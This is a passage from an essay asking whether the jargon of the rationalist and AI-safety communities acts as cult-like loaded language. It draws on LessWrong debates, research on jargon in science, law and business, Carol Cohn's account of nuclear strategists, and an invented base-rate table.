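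A sympathetic reader can take the link as a citation of an argument, which Yudkowsky had set out more fully in 2024. In *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, he imagines a salesman for a fraudulent investment fund run by Bernie Bankman. Every past investor who withdrew money after two years got back 144% of it, so the salesman says that future investors will too, and dismisses any doubt as mere theory. But his own forecast also depends on a theory, that Bankman is honest. The salesman then calls the doubters' view unfalsifiable because they can't say when the fund will collapse. Yudkowsky answers that being easy to refute doesn't make a belief likely, just as we have no reason to believe that a coin always lands heads merely because a single tail would refute it.

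The comment can also be read as a label in place of an argument. The commenter didn't say which evidence the critics had ignored. The critics had discussed the list of misbehaviour, and had answered the analogy with evolution by pointing out that evolution can adjust only an animal's genes, while training adjusts every number in the model. They had also said they weren't asking for the equivalent of a videotape. When the person who had reposted the article asked what other kind of evidence the commenter meant, the commenter quoted three of the article's requests for empirical evidence but still didn't name any evidence.

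The second reading fits the comment better. The term doesn't establish who was being rude. Yudkowsky also applied it to people who give a reason, see it refuted and then say the reason never mattered. Barnett and his colleagues accuse him of something similar, and say that whenever new evidence appears, he claims his theory was always compatible with it. Suber thought dismissing a critic for being rude was itself rude.

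But the label didn't end the discussion. Another user supplied the missing argument, that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until models are very capable, and that when researchers produce an early version in the laboratory, people dismiss it as artificial. The two sides can at least argue about that. Bankman and the colleague with the cookies have both behaved well so far. We distrust only Bankman, because we know how investment frauds work. Whether a friendly AI is more like Bankman or the colleague depends on what training does to it, and calling an argument "unfalsifiable" or "logically rude" doesn't settle that.

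Tabooing "alien" would have helped too. One reader pointed out that a superintelligent human would also be dangerous, because their preferences would differ from everyone else's. If so, a model whose faults are human could still be dangerous if it had great power.

Talk about motives distracted people more than the link did, and it required no jargon. In the comments on *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, one reader found it hard to trust the authors because their company profits from faster AI. Another answered that MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year, and a long argument followed about whether that was a lot of money. Barnett said that he had been publicly sceptical since at least 2023, before he thought of starting the company.

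### Members' complaints about jargon

In *Personal examples of semantic stopsigns*, a 2013 LessWrong post, a member reported often seeing the stopsign "humans are stupid" on the forum. The phrase contains no jargon, and people used it to explain behaviour that usually had more interesting causes.

Others complained about the coined terms. One LessWrong user thought the growing number of acronyms and new words showed that the field was turning inward. The user argued that people have an incentive to make ideas harder to understand, because mastering the vocabulary then marks them as insiders. An opponent replied that well-chosen jargon makes ideas easier to learn and that the community's record with jargon was remarkably good, but listed some failures, including "Bayesian", which the opponent thought had spread too far from its original meaning.

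The same defender said that the usual warning signs of a cult applied less to rationalists, because they gain prestige by avoiding errors in reasoning. The critic called this "absolutely false" and mentioned Leverage Research. The critic was right to object, because a community that excuses itself from the warning signs on the grounds that it knows about them is still ignoring them.

Some effective altruists want less of this vocabulary in their own movement. One blamed Yudkowsky's influence for an insular way of speaking at its conferences. Another suggested adding a rule to Bensinger's list against using odd jargon anywhere but LessWrong, and warned that telling a stranger "my model of you says you believe X" makes the speaker sound pretentious or unhinged. This critic accepted "typical mind fallacy", the mistake of assuming that other people's minds work like one's own, because a newcomer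 can guess what it means, but complained that "inferential gaps" sends people off to do "link homework".

Bensinger thought the proposed rule was too strong, and said people could follow all ten of his norms without any odd jargon. He also complained that the reader's plain-English version of one of his sentences had changed its meaning. Both had a point, since a paraphrase can lose an important distinction, and a newcomer who gives up at the second unfamiliar term will miss it anyway.

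### Written rules and rewarded criticism

A written rule against a fault is weak evidence that a group doesn't have that fault. Groups often write such rules because they have noticed the problem, but some write them to look respectable. North Korea's constitution, for example, guarantees freedom of speech. Hubbard's instruction to Scientologists never to read past a word they didn't understand sounds rather like Yudkowsky's advice, but Hubbard also decided what the words meant.

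The essays that contain the rules can also encourage overconfidence. Ozy Brennan's article in Asterisk describes an implicit promise in the Sequences that readers who learn to think better will join a small elite shaping humanity's future. Someone who believes that may be slow to suspect that a favourite word has misled them.

The treatment of members who criticise the group's words is better evidence. LessWrong users have written posts asking others to taboo "rationality", the community's name for what it teaches, and "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's early term for the kind of AI he hoped to build. Both posts received modest positive scores. A 2021 post made the same request about "outside view", a popular term for judging a case by how similar cases turned out. It has 350 points, compared with 300 for the essay in which Yudkowsky introduced tabooing. If the founder controlled the vocabulary,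 or if members were afraid to do without it, such posts should be rare and their writers should be punished, but other members publicly upvoted them.

This doesn't show that members use the method often. One user who searched LessWrong for the phrase "can we taboo" found only four examples, though people can make the request in other words. Permission to criticise words also matters less if it doesn't extend to the group's leaders and main beliefs. Hu's study group criticised people all day, in approved terms. LessWrong allows more, since its users openly dispute the orthogonality thesis and the case for extinction. According to one EA Forum commenter, LessWrong members have also criticised Yudkowsky's contemptuous way of arguing, some privately and some in public.

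Votes also leave out people who left, such as newcomers who quit after a week of unfamiliar words and former members who got tired of arguing. And a researcher at a secretive institute might upvote an attack on a popular term one evening and still use the term without complaint at work the next day.

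## Jargon in science, law and nuclear strategy

Unfamiliar words also put people off scientific papers, contracts and company memos. A critic who finds dense jargon on LessWrong therefore needs to know how much jargon ordinary professions use and how it affects the people who read and speak it. Researchers have studied both questions, mostly in fields that people don't call cults.

### Scientific papers

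In *The readability of scientific texts is decreasing over time*, Plavén-Sigray, Matheson and colleagues (2017) applied two readability formulas to 709,577 abstracts published between 1881 and 2015 in 123 journals, mostly biomedical. One of the formulas, Flesch Reading Ease, uses only sentence length and syllables per word. A score of 100 suits a ten-year-old, and scores between 0 and 30 suit college graduates. The share of abstracts scoring below zero rose from 14% in 1960 to 22% in 2015, and only two of the journals had clearly become easier to read.

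The researchers removed subject words such as "tumor" and counted 2,138 words that scientists use whatever their topic, such as "novel" and "furthermore". These general words had become more common too, so scientists having more things to name can't fully explain the trend. This suggests that a large, respectable profession can gradually develop an insiders' style without any leader imposing it.

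The trend isn't the same everywhere. *A Structural Shift in the Readability of Ophthalmology Abstracts in Late 2023* covers 198,201 abstracts from eye-medicine journals. Their readability improved very slightly from 2000 until October 2023, then declined quickly.

Readability formulas can't identify loaded words. "Doom" has one syllable and "orthogonality" has six, so Flesch's formula would penalise the more neutral term.

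It is also unclear whether jargon reduces the number of citations scientists receive. *Title, abstract and keywords*, a guide for authors, reports that papers with more common words in their abstracts tend to be cited more. But *Ten Simple (Empirical) Rules for Writing Science* found that papers that followed the usual advice about brevity and clarity tended to be cited less. Veresoglou and Agathokleous, in *On the makeup of high-impact reviews in ecology*, warn that such correlations can mislead. For example, native English speakers might prefer certain phrases and receive more citations for some other reason.

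### Effects on readers

Researchers at Ohio State University published two papers from one experiment with 650 American adults. Each person read a paragraph about self-driving cars, one about surgical robots and one about 3D printing living tissue. About half read versions with ten jargon terms per paragraph. In one sentence, the jargon version credited a robot's success to "motion scaling and tremor reduction", while the plain version described programming that made the robot's movements more precise and less shaky.

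Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019), in *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, report that readers rated the plain versions 5.27 for ease of reading on a seven-point scale, and the versions with jargon 4.57. Some readers could see a definition by moving the mouse over an underlined term. This made no measurable difference to how easy the text felt, even though the definitions used the same wording as the plain version. But readers could ignore the definitions, so the experiment is weaker evidence about definitions that people have read.

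According to Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics* (2020), people who read jargon were less interested in science afterwards and felt less qualified to discuss it. Hillary Shulman, who led the study, thinks difficult words signal to readers that they don't belong. If she is right, a glossary may help a LessWrong newcomer less than its editors hope.

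People who found the text harder also tended to argue with it more and support the technologies less. AI safety terms may likewise make the general public less willing to accept the field's conclusions, although critics fear that the terms make people accept those conclusions too easily.

But jargon can also make people less critical of a bad explanation. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 people. In one, participants read an explanation of why some sweets give off sparks when crushed. The plain version was circular, since it said only that crushing the sweets can produce visible light. Another version added that "charged leptons collide" and mentioned electromagnetic waves, but explained hardly any more. Across several such topics, the added jargon raised the average satisfaction rating from about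 2.8 to about 3.5.

Complete explanations in plain words scored about 4.4, and adding jargon didn't raise their scores. Cruz and Lombrozo conclude that people notice the gap in a circular explanation but assume the technical words fill it. Invented words such as "dryholysis" had the same effect, so readers can't have learned anything from the terms' meanings.

Cruz and Lombrozo's study is probably the best experimental evidence for the critics' claim that terms can discourage questions. Someone who asks why a well-tested AI might still be dangerous, and hears "because of mesa-optimization", may feel that the question has an answer without knowing what it is. Cruz and Lombrozo suggest that jargon might lead people to stop looking for information too early, but they measured satisfaction, not how long people kept looking.

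They also found that when people tried to write their own explanation, their satisfaction with the jargon version fell by 0.42 points and rose slightly for the plain version. People who wrote good explanations kept some of the jargon in fewer than a quarter of their attempts. This remedy resembles tabooing a word, so the finding gives the rationalists' advice some independent support.

In *Scientific jargon can be ‘satisfying’* (2025), Rogers and Shulman call the effect misleading, but a reader who can't judge a phrase like "base excision repair" may reasonably suppose that a biologist could. *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (2025) describes three experiments that failed to reproduce a related finding, that people prefer explanations with irrelevant jargon from a more basic science. In *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*,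 a survey of 1,192 people, avoiding jargon caused none of the harm that some researchers had expected, and it improved readers' opinion of the author's integrity.

These participants were outsiders who read a few paragraphs. Their answers show that jargon can exclude people or impress them, but not whether it affects the judgement of those who use it.

### Status, law and business

Insiders may use more jargon when they are unsure of their standing. *Compensatory Conspicuous Communication* (Brown) reports nine studies, including an analysis of 64,000 dissertations in which titles from lower-status universities contained more jargon. Those universities might differ in other ways, so the researchers also ran experiments in which they gave some people lower status than others. The lower-status participants used more jargon, even in live conversation. *Local and Global Status Insecurities Independently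 Predict Compensatory Jargon Use* (Galinsky, Brown and Anicich, 2024) found a similar pattern in the titles of conference posters, where both the standing of a researcher's institution and the researcher's rank among the co-authors made a difference.

LessWrong developed outside the universities and competed with them for attention. On this theory, it would probably have produced a lot of jargon even if nobody had tried to control its members. A student who fills an application with "mesa-optimizer" and "takeoff" may be doing so out of nervousness rather than because of indoctrination.

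Critics may also judge words by who says them. According to Columbia Business School, Brown's team has found that people are more likely to dismiss the same words as jargon when a low-status speaker uses them. A reader might accept "heteroskedasticity" from an economist but dismiss "orthogonality" from a blogger. Warren, who edits the British Psychological Society's research digest, also points out that audiences may see through a speaker who uses jargon to seem important.

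Lawyers put up with difficult language that they don't much like. In a 2023 study by Eric Martínez, Francis Mollica and Edward Gibson, lawyers compared contracts in traditional legal language with plain versions. According to SciTechDaily, they rated the plain contracts as better overall, equally enforceable and more likely to be signed by a client. Gibson told MIT News that the lawyers "overwhelmingly always wanted plain English", however the researchers asked. But Adams Drafting's *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese*, a commentary on contract writing, calls the study misleading because of flaws in its design.

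*Even laypeople use legalese* (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, 2024) investigates why legal language stays convoluted if lawyers don't want it. In a collection of 59 million words, the researchers found far more complicated sentences in laws than in six other kinds of English. Lawyers often put a long definition in the middle of a sentence, so readers have to remember the beginning until they reach the end. The researchers then asked 286 people to write legal texts. Participants used more convoluted sentences in official laws than in unofficial legal texts about equally complex ideas, even when they started from scratch.

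Martínez and colleagues call this the "magic spell" hypothesis, because unusual wording signals a text's special authority, as it does in a spell. Their participants knew how an authoritative text should sound without a law degree or years in a closed group.

Law also has something like Lifton's condition of ownership. Judges decide what a legal term means, and everyone in the courtroom has to accept the decision. But control over definitions is much less worrying when people can challenge it, as they can in law. Judges publish their reasons, the losing side can often appeal, and a law professor can call the ruling nonsense without losing their job.

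Some corporate language is emptier. Shane Littrell, a researcher at Cornell University, ran four studies with 1,018 working adults in the United States and Canada. Participants rated the "business savvy" of statements, some of which were real quotations from business leaders and others the output of an algorithm that strung corporate buzzwords together (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026, *New study finds link between receptivity to “corporate bullshit” and weaker leadership*). The people most impressed by such statements did worse on tests of analytic thinking and workplace decisions, and were more likely to find their company's mission statement inspiring.

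This doesn't show that the buzzwords damaged anyone's thinking, because people who reason less carefully may be easier to impress. Littrell also distinguishes being impressed by empty statements from liking corporate speech in general, so an employee who often says "stakeholder" isn't necessarily gullible. He advises anyone who finds a message impressive to restate it as a concrete claim, the same method the rationalists use.

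### Carol Cohn among the nuclear strategists

The most detailed account of a respectable profession's language changing someone's thinking comes from nuclear strategy. In the summer of 1984, Carol Cohn was one of 48 college teachers at a two-week workshop on nuclear weapons. The lecturers were "defense intellectuals", civilians who developed theories of nuclear war while moving between universities, think tanks and government. Cohn was appalled by how calmly they discussed nuclear war and wanted to know how they could think that way. She stayed for a year at the university's centre for the subject, where she attended lectures, talked to analysts and interviewed graduate students at several stages of their training.

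In *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals*, Cohn (1987) says she liked many of the male defense intellectuals she met, and found them funny, intelligent and decent. Their language bothered her more than they did. A "clean bomb" released more of its energy as blast and less as radiation. A "countervalue attack" meant destroying cities, and "collateral damage" meant dead people. Analysts described attacks on enemy missiles as "surgically clean", though official estimates of the deaths ranged from 2 million to 50 million.

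Cohn also noticed a lot of sexual and domestic imagery. Visitors to a submarine got to "pat the missile", and crews called the missile compartment the "Christmas tree farm". She warns against guessing at the men's motives from this imagery, and was more interested in how it made the weapons seem familiar and harmless.

She found the language fun to learn. The acronyms were snappy, and using them made her feel in control and that she belonged among people who knew important things. The more conversations she had in this language, the less nuclear war frightened her, partly because she was concentrating on getting the terms right. She also thinks the language let her talk as someone who might use the weapons rather than as a possible victim.

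Cohn then tried speaking ordinary English to see whether a well-informed person could discuss strategy without the jargon. However complicated her questions were, the men treated her as ignorant or simple-minded. She soon gave up and began to talk about "escalation dominance" and "subholocaust engagements", and they answered her at length.

But she could no longer say some things. The nearest expert term to "peace" was "strategic stability", which described a balance between weapons. Anyone who said "peace" sounded like a soft-headed activist. The analysts would have called questions about whether the weapons could protect a country's people, or might endanger them, separate questions outside their expertise, though not exactly forbidden ones.

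One example puzzled her until she realized that the analysts were counting surviving missiles. A magazine article concluded that if each missile carried a single warhead, whoever attacked first would be "worse off", because it takes about two warheads to destroy one missile in its silo. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles. If one side fires all of its missiles, it destroys 500 and has none left, while its victim still has 500. The attacker is worse off by that count, even though a thousand nuclear explosions have devastated the victim's country and the attacker's cities are untouched.

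The same arithmetic explains why strategists worried about missiles with ten warheads. An attacker could fire 100 missiles, destroy 500 and still have 900, which would give a frightened government a reason to shoot first. Knowing this was useful, so "strategic stability" was a good technical term for comparing arsenals. It became a problem when people treated it as an answer to the larger question of how to keep anyone from being killed.

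Cohn had expected the euphemisms and had resolved to resist them, but she found she could talk about nuclear weapons for days without thinking of the people they would burn. She would get excited about a new strategic argument for promising never to use nuclear weapons first, then realise with horror that she had forgotten the moral one. At other times she compared two arms-control proposals and discovered, after much effort, that both assumed the arms race should be managed instead of ended. She had known about that assumption before she came, but had somehow stopped taking it into account.

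In Lifton's terms, this is strong testimony of constriction, even though nobody had threatened Cohn. Hu Wei-han, by contrast, learned his phrases while watched by officials who could ruin him, and he came to hate the system as he recited them. The workshop gave Cohn comfortable rooms, a large fee and lunches with prominent people. She could leave whenever she liked, and the worst penalty she describes for speaking plainly was condescension.

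Compression was everywhere in the language. Closure was partial, since people could argue for hours within the theory but not easily about its purpose. Polarity was milder than in Hu's study group, although "idealistic activist" was an insult. Ownership was harder to find, because no single person decided what the words meant, and insiders mocked some of them. Many analysts scorned President Reagan's name for one missile, "the Peacekeeper", and a man who had once chosen targets for the Pentagon told Cohn that plans for limited nuclear war were ridiculous.

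Her account comes from one observer who already opposed American nuclear policy, and nobody tested her reasoning before and after she learned the jargon. A strategist might say she had come to understand the subject. Wanting powerful men to take her seriously could also have changed her, even if they had used plainer words. But the changes she describes went against her own intentions, so they are harder to dismiss as a critic finding what she was looking for.

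Cohn doubted that changing the words would be enough. A planner who had to say "mass murder" instead of "collateral damage" would still be using a model in which calm leaders exchange exactly the right number of missiles. She also came to suspect that officials made many decisions for other reasons and used the theory to justify them afterwards. By the end of her year she was less interested in the language, and other newcomers told her that they stopped noticing it after a while. She still believed that learning the language had added to her knowledge and changed how she thought.

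A working-paper version came out of an August 1987 conference in Ireland hosted by IGCC, a University of California institute. IGCC now includes the work among the influential ideas from its past (IGCC, 2025).

### Euphemism and alarm

Cohn's case rules out one easy defence of AI safety vocabulary, that the field isn't a cult. Nuclear strategy wasn't a cult either, so AI safety's language could still affect how people think. The case also weakens the critics' argument. If a university centre with no guru, which people were free to leave, can narrow what a person thinks about, then narrowed thinking is poor evidence of a high-control group.

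Unlike "collateral damage", "p(doom)" draws attention to death, so it avoids the fault Cohn found most disturbing. A person who heard a general predict "limited collateral damage" might not think to ask how many people would die, but a person who hears that AI could kill everyone is likely to ask why, or to walk away.

Alarm can narrow thought too. Next to human extinction, questions about discrimination or lost jobs may look petty, and someone who raises them may seem not to understand the stakes. The person who told Ozy Brennan that AI risk gave the Zizians a story in which they mattered was describing an extreme case. Frightened listeners also don't always ask good questions. Philip Ball made this complaint about the journalists who reported Evan Hubinger's estimate.

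"P(doom)" also has something in common with the strategists' slang. Cohn noticed that analysts called the president's airborne command post "kneecap", after its initials, and thought the joke made it easier to discuss the absurd idea of directing a nuclear war from a plane. "What's your p(doom)?" is slightly jokey too. Two friends might argue cheerfully over whether the answer is 8% or 12%. If doom means extinction, that difference is 320 million expected deaths in a population of about eight billion. The friends may still be serious people who have got used to the notation.

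"Alignment" is closer to euphemism. Someone who hears that a model "showed some misalignment" can't tell whether to be amused or frightened.

Cohn's observation about "peace" suggests a better test than counting euphemisms, which is whether people in a field can still ask if its technology should be built. She had arrived wanting to ask whether there should be any nuclear weapons, but found that strategic language led her to compare good ones with bad ones. Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp's complaint about superintelligence is similar, but the comparison with nuclear strategy favours AI safety as a whole. Yudkowsky can say "Don't build it" and remain prominent in the field, whereas Cohn's analysts heard "peace" as the mark of an amateur. The question may be harder to ask within a company whose business is building AI. Repeated interviews like Cohn's with new employees over their first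 year would be a good way to find out.

The fields may also share a habit of reasoning. Cohn objected that planners couldn't know what the Soviet Union intended, so they prepared for whatever it could do, and then came to believe that it intended to do it. People who treat the orthogonality thesis as a forecast make a similar mistake, though preparing for the worst case may still be wise.

### How strong a sign jargon is

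A group's jargon is much weaker evidence about the group than how it treats members who drop the jargon. In an invented example, 100 of 2,000 specialist groups are high-control. Jargon appears in 95% of the high-control groups and 90% of the rest. Members who put the group's ideas in other words lose a job, a home or their friends in 70% of the high-control groups and 5% of the rest.

| Sign (invented figures) | High-control groups with it | Other groups with it | Chance that a group with the sign is high-control |
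|---|---|---|---|
| Jargon | 95 of 100 | 1,710 of 1,900 | 95 ÷ 1,805 = 5.3% |
| Punishment for rephrasing | 70 of 100 | 95 of 1,900 | 70 ÷ 165 = 42% |
| Condescension towards plain speech | 80 of 100 | 950 of 1,900 | 80 ÷ 1,030 = 7.8% |

Finding jargon raises the chance that a group is high-control from 5% to only about 5.3%, because nearly every specialist group has some. Finding punishment raises it to about 42%, which is still below half because ordinary groups far outnumber high-control ones. Finding no punishment lowers it to about 1.6%, because only 30 of the 1,835 groups without it are high-control.

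The third row shows why a critic has to define punishment carefully. The men at Cohn's centre patronised her for speaking plain English, and Alex Turner met some pushback for questioning alignment terms. Both experiences are unpleasant, but people in many professions could tell similar stories. If a critic counts awkward conversations as punishment, then punishment is common everywhere and loses most of its value as a sign of loaded language.

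Several signs together can make a stronger case. Suppose 60% of high-control groups, but only 10% of the others, also tell members to cut off outside friends. If this were independent of punishment within each kind of group, finding both signs would raise the chance that a group is high-control to about 82%. In practice, leaders who do one probably often do the other, so the second sign would add less.

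Nobody knows the real percentages, and changing them can change the result considerably. If 20% of ordinary specialist groups punished rephrasing, instead of 5%, finding punishment alone would raise the chance to only about 16%. The result for jargon changes much less. Even if only half of ordinary specialist groups had jargon, finding it would raise the chance from 5% to about 9%.
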